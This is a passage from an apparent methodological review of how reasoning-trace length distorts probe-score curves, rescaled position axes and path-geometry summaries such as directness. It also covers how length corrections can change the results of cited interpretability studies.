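so it moves by only $1/t$ of any new deviation. Suppose the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 for the last 100 tokens of a trace. The running mean ends at 0.32 if the trace has 500 tokens and at 0.21 if it has 5,000. A flat late curve may therefore mean only that the trace is long.

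A running mean can also make a brief event look lasting. Goel and colleagues plotted a probe's score on the running mean of the hidden states for three sequences with a planted error and three without. The error curves rose above the detection threshold once the wrong number entered the average, and they stayed there. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, since every later mean includes the corrupted part. The plot can't show whether the model kept representing the error or did so only briefly. A 20-token burst that raises the score by 1 still adds 0.2 to the running mean at token 100, but only 0.02 at token 1,000.

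In the same study, averaging activations let a probe detect errors before the model had done any computation across tokens. At layer 0, a probe on the mean reached an AUROC of about 0.91 in one model, while a probe on the last token performed at chance. Each layer-0 vector depends only on its own token, so the mean is roughly a tally of the words present, which a probe can use to spot the wrong number in the text. At the best layers, probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants but were near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong (0.47 to 0.53).

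Averaging activations over whole inputs before comparing them has a similar side effect. Kirin points out that text shared by two inputs of different lengths does not cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. If two conversations share 240 tokens and then have replies of 60 and 120 tokens, the shared part makes up 80% of the first average and 67% of the second.

If a probe is a weighted sum, averaging its token scores gives the same result as scoring the average of the token vectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the tokens first, so the individual scores can be plotted.

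Maximum scores grow with trace length even if the scores are pure noise. The expected maximum of independent standard normal scores is about 2.5 after 100 draws and 3.2 after 1,000. With an alarm threshold of 3, about 13% of pure-noise traces would trigger the alarm by token 100 and 74% by token 1,000. Correlation between neighboring scores slows this growth but does not stop it.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the running maximum of each feature rather than of the scores. Their probe turns each hidden state into a list of learned features, keeps the highest value of each feature so far, and then computes a weighted sum of those values, with some weights positive and some negative. Suppose two features have weights $+1$ and $-1$, and the first two tokens have values $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$. The token scores are 2 and $-2$, so the running maximum of the scores stays at 2. The highest feature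 values so far are $(2, 0)$ and then $(2, 3)$, so the probe's score falls from 2 to $-1$. Their curve can go down, but it cannot show a feature switching off.

It also tends to flatten with time. If a feature's values are independent draws, the chance that token $t$ sets a new record is $1/t$, so the expected number of records is about 7.5 in 1,000 tokens and only 8.9 in 4,000. Measures of how often or how much the curve moves per token therefore fall as traces get longer.

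Pooling with a fixed memory avoids much of this. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, where an average can dilute a short harmful passage. They tested an exponential moving average as one alternative, which gives the newest token a fixed weight. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes an average over a window of fixed width. Both react as quickly at token 5,000 as at token 500. When used as classifiers, both then take the highest value over the whole input, which makes the final score depend on length again. An analyst who wants a curve needs the values from before that step.

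| Curve | Value at token $t$ | How length affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest token | $s_t$ | No built-in effect, but noisy |
| Running mean | average of $s_1, \dots, s_t$ | Responds more slowly as $t$ grows |
| Running maximum | highest of $s_1, \dots, s_t$ | Can only rise, and changes less often |
| Exponential moving average | $\alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)$ times the previous value | Same response at every $t$ |
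| Rolling mean | average of the last $w$ scores | Same response once $t$ reaches $w$ |

Trace length may have affected one of the results in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of the probe curves to predict errors in mathematics. It reached an AUROC of 85.7% using the first 5% of each trace, but only 80.9% using the first 500 tokens. Yet 500 tokens is more than 5% of any trace shorter than 10,000 tokens, and three-quarters of these traces had fewer than about 2,600. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that the useful signal is in the long traces. That would explain why the classifier did better with the first 5% than with the first 50 tokens, but not why it did better than with the first 500.

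A more likely explanation is that the classifier can infer a trace's length from a 5% slice. The slice has about 20 tokens in a 400-token trace and 130 in a 2,600-token trace, and wrong answers tend to come from longer traces. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the token count from the classifier's inputs, but features such as the rate of change of a cumulative maximum can still depend on it.

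## Rescaling every trace to 0–100 per cent

Once every token has a score, an analyst still needs a common axis to compare traces of different lengths. The simplest choice is to rescale each trace so that its first token is at 0% and its last is at 100%.

### The procedure and its assumption

Let trace $i$ have $T_i$ tokens and scores $s_i(t)$. The analyst picks a grid of fractions, for example 101 of them from 0% to 100%, and reads the score at token $uT_i$ for each fraction $u$, taking the first token for 0%. When $uT_i$ isn't a whole number, linear interpolation fills in the value. In a 1,250-token trace the 33% mark falls at token 412.5, so its value lies halfway between the scores at tokens 412 and 413. The average over $n$ traces is

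$$\bar g(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(uT_i).$$

Every trace contributes one value at every point on the rescaled axis, so the mix of easy and hard questions stays the same throughout. In the running example, the means over traces still running ended at 0.52 in A and 0.40 in B. After rescaling, both conditions have a mean of 0.40 from the 20% mark onward, which is the correct average of the levels at which the traces settle.

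Rescaling also aligns the ends of the traces, which helps when the event of interest happens as the model finishes. In *Why2Speak*, probes predicted whether Qwen3-8B would decide to speak up in a conversation. Their AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

Rescaling assumes that all traces follow one common curve at different speeds, $s_i(t) \approx f(t/T_i)$. A 4,000-token trace would then follow the same curve as a 1,000-token trace, with the setup, calculation and checking each taking four times as many tokens.

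### What happens when the assumption fails

Suppose every trace has an event at token 200, perhaps because the model spends about that long restating the question. The event falls at 20% of a 1,000-token trace and at 5% of a 4,000-token one.

In the running example, every score is raised by 0.3 for the first 200 tokens. Those tokens are the first 20% of the 1,000-token traces but only the first 10% of the 2,000-token ones. Half the traces in A are 1,000 tokens long, compared with a fifth in B.

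| Fraction of trace | Mean in A | Mean in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 to 20% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 20 to 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The middle row comes from $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3$ in A and $0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.3$ in B. A reader would think the opening effect lasts longer in A, but it lasts 200 tokens in every trace. The still-running mean has the opposite fault, since it gets the opening right and the late level wrong.

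Slopes change too. If $g(u) = s(uT)$, then

$$g'(u) = T\,s'(uT),$$

so rescaling multiplies each trace's slope by its length. Suppose a score starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per thousand tokens in every trace, correct traces have 2,000 tokens and incorrect ones have 4,000. On the rescaled axis the incorrect traces climb to 0.4 and the correct ones to 0.2. The incorrect traces look twice as steep, and at the 50% mark they score 0.2 against 0.1. At any given token there is no difference at all.

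Analysts should therefore calculate rates, such as how far the hidden state moves per token, before rescaling. The grid can also miss short events. With 101 points, neighboring points are about 10 tokens apart in a 1,000-token trace and 40 apart in a 4,000-token one. A 20-token burst covers two grid points in the first trace but has only about an even chance of covering one in the second.

### Shorter traces that are not faster ones

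Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) test the uniform-stretching assumption in *Reasoning Shift*, although they were studying something else. They gave models the same mathematics problems with and without a long, irrelevant passage of Shakespeare in front. The passage made the reasoning much shorter. They also identified where in each trace the model first stated a candidate answer.

For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. Uniform compression would have shortened both by about 31%. Two other models show a larger imbalance. (The percentages in the last column are ratios of averages, because the published figures are averages over problems.)

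| Model | First candidate answer, without and with the passage (tokens) | Whole trace, without and with (tokens) | Position on the rescaled axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797, 698 | 3,421, 2,375 | 23%, 29% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574, 516 | 4,689, 2,545 | 12%, 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656, 638 | 1,929, 1,227 | 34%, 52% |

All three models reached a first answer slightly sooner with the distracting passage present. On the rescaled axis they appear to reach it later, by 18 percentage points for Gemma. If a probe score jumped whenever the model found an answer, distraction would appear to slow the model down on a rescaled plot.

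A rough way to grade the assumption is to suppose that the position of the first answer grows as $T^k$. Uniform stretching means $k = 1$, and an answer that always comes at the same token means $k = 0$. For Qwen3-32B the averages give

$$k = \frac{\ln(698/797)}{\ln(2375/3421)} \approx 0.36,$$

and the other two models give about 0.17 and 0.06. All three are much closer to a fixed token count than to uniform stretching.

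The traces seem to be shorter mainly because the models do less checking. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within the new tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of filler came before the problem. A trace that ends early for this reason resembles a long trace with the end missing, so rescaling both to 0–100 per cent lines up the short trace's calculation with the long trace's checking.

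These figures compare prompts, and short and long traces under a single prompt may differ in another way, particularly if the long ones come from harder problems where the first answer takes longer to find. An analyst can check by plotting the token position of a recognizable event against trace length. Rescaling is reasonable if the points lie near a straight line through the origin.

### Experience from gait research

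People who study walking have long used this rescaling. Pataky (2022) explains that they routinely interpolate recordings of different durations onto a scale such as percent of stride, and that this is the linear form of a broader family of methods called registration. *Kinematic gait differences in preschool children with autism spectrum disorder* (2026), for example, rescales every gait cycle to 101 points.

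Honert and Pataky (2021), in *Timing of gait events affects whole trajectory analyses*, examined how much the results depend on where the cycle begins. They compared two walking speeds, cutting and aligning the recordings at each of 40 repeatable events, such as foot contact, and counted how often a test for differences along the curve was significant. Alijanpour, Riis and Russell (2023) note in *Analysis of Continuous Gait Data Requires Temporal Alignment of Gait Phases* that the outcome was sensitive to the choice of starting event, and suggest that meaningful comparisons may also require aligning the phases within each stride.

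Walking should be easy to rescale because strides repeat, have physical boundaries, and don't differ in duration by a factor of ten for the same person. Reasoning traces have none of these advantages, and their boundaries also depend on the analyst. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens and then writes a 500-token answer, an event at token 1,500 is 75% of the way through the reasoning but 60% of the way through the whole response.

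The same thing can happen at the other end of the axis. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, drew heatmaps of probe accuracy for two large models on an axis that includes the prompt. Reasoning begins later on the axis for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to GPT-OSS's shorter traces, where the prompt takes up a larger share of the sequence.

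### Hidden-state movement on a rescaled axis

Furuya and Tanimura used relative position to compare correct and incorrect responses from a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, and an ordinary one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At every token $t$ and layer $\ell$ they measured how far the hidden state had moved since the previous token, and how far it was from the state one layer below:

$$a_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_{t-1}^{(\ell)} \rVert, \qquad b_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_t^{(\ell-1)} \rVert.$$

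They interpolated these onto a common axis and subtracted the average for incorrect responses from the average for correct ones. In the reasoning model, correct responses showed more movement between tokens, mostly near the end and across many of the higher layers. Correct and incorrect responses also differed late in the change between neighboring layers, but only at a few depths. In the ordinary model, they differed little anywhere.

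Furuya and Tanimura's trajectories cover the whole response, including the answer after the reasoning. A 300-token answer fills the last 30% of a 1,000-token response but only the last 7.5% of a 4,000-token one. Correct responses tend to be shorter, so at the 85% mark, for example, more of them have reached the answer. Some of the late contrast between correct and incorrect responses could therefore be a difference between answering and reasoning. They also limited most models to 16,384 tokens, and the 100% mark of a response cut off at that limit would fall in the middle of its reasoning.

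From the heatmaps they developed a single statistic, the Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition, or StALT. It averages the movement between tokens, giving more weight to layers where the state is changing most from the layer below:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,a_{t,\ell}, \qquad w_{t,\ell} = \frac{e^{b_{t,\ell}}}{\sum_{k} e^{b_{t,k}}}.$$

The weighting works almost like choosing one layer per token. When Furuya and Tanimura used only the layer with the largest $b$, the AUROC for predicting correctness changed by at most 0.0003 in ten combinations of model and benchmark.

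StALT has no position axis, but it is closely related to the rescaled curve, because the average of a trace's scores over its tokens is the area under that curve. If every trace opened with the same number of tokens of extra movement, the opening would make up a larger share of short responses, which are more often correct, and would raise their StALT more.

Furuya and Tanimura use a dilution argument to explain an awkward result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-4B had its highest StALT with thinking switched off, when its outputs were shortest. Turning thinking on raised accuracy and made outputs nearly three times as long as those of the base model or the non-thinking setting, but StALT fell back to the base model's level. They suggest that long stretches of recalling facts and comparing options dilute the average.

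The obvious baseline is to predict that shorter responses are correct. The table gives the AUROC of both methods for two of the five reasoning models. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, StALT | Qwen3-8B, token count | gpt-oss-20b, StALT | gpt-oss-20b, token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
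| GPQA-Diamond | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Across the three Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, StALT beats the token count in nine of fifteen comparisons, ties in four and loses in two. The margins are small, at most 0.05. In the other two reasoning models, the token count beats StALT in all ten comparisons.

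A statistic could match the token count while measuring something else, so Furuya and Tanimura also sorted responses into groups of similar length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within them. This is good evidence that StALT captures information beyond length, but the test covers only Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, and the groups are coarse enough for length to vary inside them.

They also recalculated StALT on the reasoning alone, without the final answer, and the AUROC hardly changed. The answer's varying share is therefore less of a concern for StALT, but it could still affect the heatmaps.

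One of their experiments shows that a changing mix of responses can still affect an average that includes every trace. They gave Qwen3-4B part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. Average StALT fell when the model was given half the solution and returned almost to its original level when it was given the full one. Among both correct and incorrect responses, StALT fell as the model was given more of the solution. The overall average recovered because the extra help produced more correct responses, which have higher StALT.

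### Jumps that average into a ramp

An average curve can rise smoothly when no individual trace does. Suppose the score in each trace jumps once from 0.2 to 0.8, and the jumps are spread evenly between the 20% and 80% marks. The average is a straight line from 0.2 to 0.8. At the halfway mark it equals 0.5, a value that no trace ever has. In general, if $F(u)$ is the share of traces that have jumped by fraction $u$, then

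$$\bar g(u) = 0.2 + 0.6\,F(u),$$

so the shape of the average describes when the jumps happen and contains no information about how quickly any one trace changes.

Rescaling can by itself spread out the positions of the jumps. If every trace jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at token 400, and lengths vary evenly from 500 to 2,000 tokens, the average plotted against token count is a single step. On the rescaled axis, the jumps fall anywhere from 20% to 80%, so the average climbs gradually, reaching 0.47 at the 30% mark, 0.60 at 40% and 0.68 at 50%.

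Psychologists have known about this problem at least since William Estes's 1956 paper on what group learning curves can show about individuals. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued that the gradual learning curve of a group of animals often hides abrupt changes in each animal. Gradual and abrupt changes are harder to tell apart when the individual records are noisy. Latimer and colleagues reported in 2015 that neurons in the monkey parietal cortex, whose average firing ramps up before a decision, were better described as stepping between firing rates on single trials. Other neuroscientists disputed the analysis, mainly over which models of ramping and stepping to compare.

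The same question arises with *Reasoning Theater*. Boppana and colleagues tested three ways of predicting the model's eventual multiple-choice answer from the first part of a trace: applying a probe that pools the activations so far, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having a second language model read the text so far. They plotted the accuracy of each method against relative position in the trace.

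On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of mostly recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from early in the reasoning, while the text reader reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer can be read from its activations. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods rose gradually.

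To quantify the contrast, they compared the slopes of the probe and text-reader curves in bins of 5% and averaged the differences. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The average slope over the whole axis is the final value minus the first, so these figures mostly reflect how much more the text reader's curve rose than the probe's. They depend very little on how the axis was stretched, so the problems described above should have little effect on the contrast between the benchmarks.

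The gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond is harder to interpret. At any point in a single trace, the predicted answer either matches the final answer or doesn't, so the trace's accuracy is always 0 or 1. The average would be smooth whether the model's confidence builds slowly within each trace or shifts suddenly at different points in different traces. In one MMLU-Redux example from Boppana and colleagues, about Python syntax, the probe's confidence in one answer was about 90% until the model's reasoning identified a difference between two versions of the language and the model changed its answer.

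The spread of scores at one position helps distinguish the two cases. In the first example, half the traces are at 0.2 and half at 0.8 at the midpoint, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. If every trace rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over the same interval, all of them would be near 0.5 at the midpoint. A histogram there would show two clusters in the first case and one in the second, provided the token-level noise is small compared with the jump. The scores should not be running means, because a running mean turns a jump into a ramp within a single trace.

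### Fraction of trace uses the future

A token's position on the 0–100 per cent scale depends on the trace's final length, which is unknown while the model is still writing. A rescaled curve can therefore describe finished traces, but it cannot show how well a monitor would work during generation.

The final length is also a clue to the outcome. In the earlier example, the score rose by 0.1 per thousand tokens in every trace, so it depended only on the number of tokens. At the 50% mark, it separates correct traces (0.1) from incorrect ones (0.2) perfectly. At token 1,000, both groups score 0.1, so the score can't distinguish them.

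Furuya and Tanimura tested StALT on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each response. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.69, 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.74 for the full response. They consider these results promising for online monitoring. But cutting a response at 25% requires knowing its full length. A test of a live monitor would instead stop every trace at the same token, say 500, and score those still running.

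Some features have the same problem even when no plot is rescaled. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* includes a feature that divides the position of the highest probe score by the length of the trace, which can't be computed until the model finishes.

Besides plotting rescaled curves, Boppana and colleagues tested their probe during generation. They trained it on random opening portions of responses and stopped the model the first time the probe's confidence in an answer passed a threshold. This rule uses only the tokens written so far. With DeepSeek-R1, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

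## Single-number summaries and corrections for length

Reducing each trace to one number, such as its directness, avoids stretching the traces onto a common axis. But most of these numbers still depend on how many steps the trace has.

### Path length, displacement and curvature

Let $h_0, \dots, h_N$ be the sampled hidden states of one trace at one layer. Directness $D$ is the net displacement $\Delta$ divided by the path length $L$:

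$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad \Delta = \lVert h_N - h_0 \rVert, \qquad D = \frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north has a length of 7, a displacement of 5 and a directness of 5/7, or about 0.71. Directness ranges from 0 for a path that returns to its start to 1 for a straight path.

Curvature describes how sharply the path bends. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate it as one divided by the radius of the circle that passes through three consecutive states. A sharp bend fits a small circle and so has high curvature. Their second summary, curvature variability, is the standard deviation of these values along the trace. It is low if the path bends by a similar amount throughout, whether the bends are gentle or sharp. Doubling the size of every step halves the curvature, so models or layers with larger activations can have lower values for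 that reason alone.

### Why longer paths are less direct

Suppose the states follow a random walk, in which each step has length $s$ and an independent random direction. The squared displacement is then $Ns^2$ plus cross-terms that average to zero. Displacement therefore grows like $s\sqrt{N}$, while path length is $sN$, so

$$D \approx \frac{s\sqrt{N}}{sN} = N^{-1/2}.$$

The directness of a random walk is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400, even though the rule for each step is the same. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so individual walks stay close to these values.

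Directness changes with length differently for other kinds of movement. If the states scatter independently around a fixed point, the first and last are about as far apart as any two neighbors, so directness is about $1/N$, or 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.0025 after 400. If each step combines a random part of length 1 with a constant drift of 0.1, directness is 0.14 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 400, and it levels off near 0.10. The right correction for length therefore depends on how the states move, which the analyst is trying to find out.

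Curvature doesn't decline in this way, because it depends only on neighboring states. In the random walk above, it is about $\sqrt{2}/s$ at any length. Its variability can still be related to length in real traces, for example if the activations move differently late in a long trace.

Researchers who study animal movement faced this problem first. *How to reliably estimate the tortuosity of an animal's path* (Benhamou, 2004) compared straightness, which is the same ratio as directness, with sinuosity and fractal dimension. Straightness is unreliable for winding search paths that end near where they began, according to *track metrics*, a guide to the animal-tracking software radiatR. Sinuosity uses turning angles and step lengths, so it remains meaningful when net displacement is small.

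### Three summaries that predict correctness

Vilas and colleagues used related measures to predict whether a trace leads to a correct answer. They divided each trace into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each one. Let $v_n$ be the change from one segment to the next and $u$ the change from the first segment to the last. For a trace with $N$ segments, their measures at each layer are

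$$\text{Net Change} = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative Change} = \sum_{n=2}^{N} \lVert v_n \rVert, \qquad \text{Aligned Change} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \cos(v_n, u).$$

Aligned Change is high if most individual changes point toward the final state. It equals directness if all the changes are the same size.

Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models on science questions, competition mathematics and route-planning problems. The average AUROCs were 0.71 for Net Change, 0.74 for Cumulative Change (smaller values predicted a correct answer) and 0.73 for Aligned Change. They concluded that correct traces make larger and better-directed shifts, while incorrect ones wander more.

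Length alone could produce the same pattern. The table compares random walks of 10 and 20 segments in which every change between segments has size 1. The last column lists the correlations with accuracy from Vilas and colleagues.

| Measure | 10 segments | 20 segments | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Change | 0.30 | 0.22 | +0.28 |
| Cumulative Change | 9 | 19 | −0.38 |
| Aligned Change | 0.33 | 0.23 | +0.32 |

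Incorrect traces tend to be longer, and in all three rows the longer walk has the kind of value that Vilas and colleagues found in incorrect traces. The longer walk ends farther from its start (4.4 units, compared with 3.0), but its Net Change is lower because the formula divides by the number of segments to control for length. Displacement in a random walk grows only with the square root of length, so this division overcorrects.

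Vilas and colleagues tested a length-based rule that generates five answers and chooses the one with the fewest tokens. On average, it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote. But this rule chooses among answers to the same question, while the AUROCs pool traces from all questions, where length also helps separate easy questions from hard ones. An AUROC for length alone would have been a better comparison.

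Their early-prediction results are more persuasive. They recalculated Net Change and Cumulative Change every 500 tokens, using only the text up to that point, and the AUROC passed 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. All traces still running at a given token have the same number of segments, so segment count can't explain a difference among them, though the difficulty of the question still could.

### Harder problems, straighter paths

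Gjølbye and colleagues studied how directness relates to difficulty. They used 1,500 problems, split equally between competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether any assignment of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions). They paired each of six reasoning models with an ordinary model as a baseline. Two of the reasoning models share the baseline Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so there are only five different baselines.

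To turn the results of their 32 models into a difficulty scale, they fitted a Rasch model, which psychologists use for test questions. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance of solving one that is one unit easier. The resulting difficulties agree moderately with outside measures. Their rank correlations are 0.55 with the ratings of the programming problems, 0.42 with the difficulty levels of the mathematics problems, and 0.56 with the number of conditions in the satisfiability problems.

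They then averaged directness over the runs of each problem and fitted a line to predict it from the average trace length $N_i$ in tokens:

$$\bar D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The line is fitted separately for each model and layer. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the paths for problem $i$ are straighter than the line predicts from their length. The main result is the rank correlation between this residual and difficulty, called the corrected coupling.

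In programming, the median coupling for the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Harder problems had less direct paths overall, but more direct paths than their length would predict. The corrected medians for all three domains were:

| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

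The reasoning models and the baselines differ clearly only in programming. In satisfiability, their coupling is almost the same, so reasoning training can't be the cause there. Curvature variability has a similar pattern. In programming, its median corrected coupling was −0.52 for the reasoning models and −0.02 for the baselines, so the reasoning models' paths bend more evenly on harder problems. In satisfiability, it was −0.07 for both.

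Several other checks support the programming result. All six reasoning models had a positive coupling, and it appeared at all five layers. It exceeded the baseline within both correct and incorrect traces, but was much weaker in incorrect ones (+0.10, compared with +0.40). For one model with 30 runs per problem, the coupling was +0.51 with all the runs and averaged +0.44 in random subsets of five.

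Gjølbye and colleagues also found that the coupling in programming was already present in the first 10% of each trace, which suggests that it doesn't depend on how the trace ends. But 10% of a long trace contains more steps than 10% of a short one, so this test doesn't remove the effect of length.

Another test removed from the hidden states the directions that a linear probe could use to predict difficulty. After three rounds of removal in programming, a probe could explain only 1.2% of the variance in difficulty, down from 21.5%, but the coupling stayed at 0.483. Gjølbye and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions encoding difficulty don't produce the geometry. The result is less surprising because the model has 3,584 dimensions, and removing a few would barely change any distance unless the states moved mainly along those few.

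### The result depends on the correction

The appendix repeats the analysis with three other corrections. The first predicts directness from $N^{-1/2}$ instead of $\log N$. The second, the log-log correction, predicts the logarithm of directness from $\log N$. The third compares problems within bins of similar length. The table shows the rank correlation between each alternative's results and those of the main correction, followed by the median coupling for curvature variability in programming.

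| Correction | Agreement on directness | Agreement on curvature variability | Curvature coupling, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log N$ (main) | | | −0.50 |
| $N^{-1/2}$ | +0.96 | +0.96 | −0.46 |
| Log-log | −0.003 | +0.95 | −0.25 |
| Length bins | −0.62 | +0.50 | −0.02 |

These figures matter as much as the headline result. For directness, the log-log results are unrelated to the main ones, and the binned results tend to be in the opposite order. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines in programming remains under all four corrections, though its size varies. They describe curvature variability as the more stable measure, and its results agree better across methods, but its coupling almost disappears when they compare problems of similar length.

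Unless lengths vary enormously, $\log N$ is nearly a linear function of $N^{-1/2}$, so correcting for either removes almost the same thing. The close agreement between the two corrections is therefore weaker support than it looks. The log-log version is more flexible because it estimates the exponent from the data. It can fit both a random walk ($N^{-1/2}$) and independent scatter ($N^{-1}$), whereas the main correction fits neither exactly.

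The alternatives also have weaknesses. The log-log correction measures proportional differences, so it gives more weight to small absolute differences among long traces. Traces in a wide bin still differ in length. In a random walk, directness falls from 0.032 at 1,000 steps to 0.022 at 2,000, so a bin covering that range would still contain a substantial effect of length.

A correction with the wrong functional form can create a pattern by itself. The table shows the results of fitting a straight line in $\log N$ to four random walks.

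| Steps | Directness | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.0900 | +0.010 |
| 400 | 0.0500 | 0.0613 | −0.011 |
| 1,600 | 0.0250 | 0.0325 | −0.0075 |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 0.0038 | +0.009 |

The true curve flattens out while the fitted line keeps falling, so the residuals rise with length from 400 steps on. Suppose each length has the same number of problems, and difficulty increases with length except that the 100-step problems are slightly harder than the 400-step ones. The correction then changes the rank correlation between directness and difficulty from −0.8 to +0.4, even though every trace follows the same random walk.

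This example shows a risk but does not by itself refute the paper. If the real traces were plain random walks, the $N^{-1/2}$ correction would fit them perfectly and no coupling would remain, but applying that correction gave results close to the main ones. Gjølbye and colleagues also checked for leftover effects of length. In programming, the residuals for directness had little rank correlation with length, while those for curvature variability kept a moderate negative one. The directness check makes a large leftover trend unlikely. But a rank correlation detects steady rises and falls and can miss a U shape, as in the four-walk example, where it is only −0.2. Plotting the residuals against length and fitting a flexible curve to them is a better test.

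Averaging directness over runs before correcting for length can distort comparisons between problems. Two random walks of 400 steps each have an average directness of 0.050. If the walks have 100 and 700 steps, the average length is still 400 but the average directness is 0.069. Harder problems could therefore look straighter after the correction if their trace lengths vary more. Correcting each run before averaging would avoid this, provided the correction accurately describes how directness changes with length.

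### Length as a consequence of difficulty

Even a perfect correction for length changes the quantity being estimated. Difficulty affects length, and length affects directness, so length is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. The uncorrected coupling describes the whole difference between easy and hard problems, including the part that arises because hard problems take longer, while the corrected coupling describes the difference when their traces are equally long. Both are legitimate estimands, and Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting both.

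Correcting for length can make difficulty appear to affect the straightness of a path when it doesn't. Suppose a trace takes 1,000 tokens for each level of difficulty plus 1,000 for each false start, and only false starts make the path less straight. A level 1 problem with two false starts and a level 3 problem with none both take 3,000 tokens. When the correction compares these equally long traces, the harder problem has the straighter path, but only because it had fewer false starts.

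Gjølbye and colleagues remove length from directness but not from difficulty, which makes the result a semi-partial correlation. A partial correlation removes length from both. For ordinary linear correlations, with $r_{BN}$ as the correlation between difficulty and log length, the two are related by

$$r_{\text{semi-partial}} = r_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{1 - r_{BN}^2}.$$

This is only approximate for rank correlations. If two models both have a partial correlation of 0.5, but length and difficulty correlate at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, their semi-partial correlations are 0.30 and 0.48. The models would appear to differ even though only the correlation between length and difficulty differs. This effect can't turn a zero into a positive value, so it doesn't explain the contrast in programming, but it could change the size of the gap.

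### Holding length fixed

An analyst can also compare traces of nearly the same length instead of modeling the effect of length. Matching doesn't require assuming a curve for that effect, but the groups must overlap in length. In the AIME 2024 data from Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, the median trace had 5,752 words when the answer was correct and 14,898 when it was wrong. Matching would discard many short correct traces and long wrong ones, and the result would apply only to the lengths that both groups share. StALT's check within groups of similar length is a version of this approach.

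Measuring straightness in windows of fixed length keeps more of the data. *Collective search in ants* calculates straightness over stretches of path 40 millimeters long. *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, a study of termites, uses five-second windows and averages the results for each animal. A long path then has more windows, but its length doesn't automatically lower its score. The average describes local movement, though, so a path could be nearly straight within every window and still form a large circle.

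Gjølbye and colleagues compared 100-token windows in which the model often changed strategy with windows from the same trace in which it seldom did. Directness differed significantly in five of seven models, but the differences were small. They conclude that difficulty and geometry are linked mainly at the level of the whole trace. Length also has the most influence at that level.

Paths across layers avoid the problem of unequal length because every input passes through the same number of layers. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, measured the length, speed and curvature of such paths and tried to use them to identify correct answers. The results varied between benchmarks, and no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model itself. Even when all paths have the same number of steps, a summary may still contain little information about correctness.

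### Simple baselines

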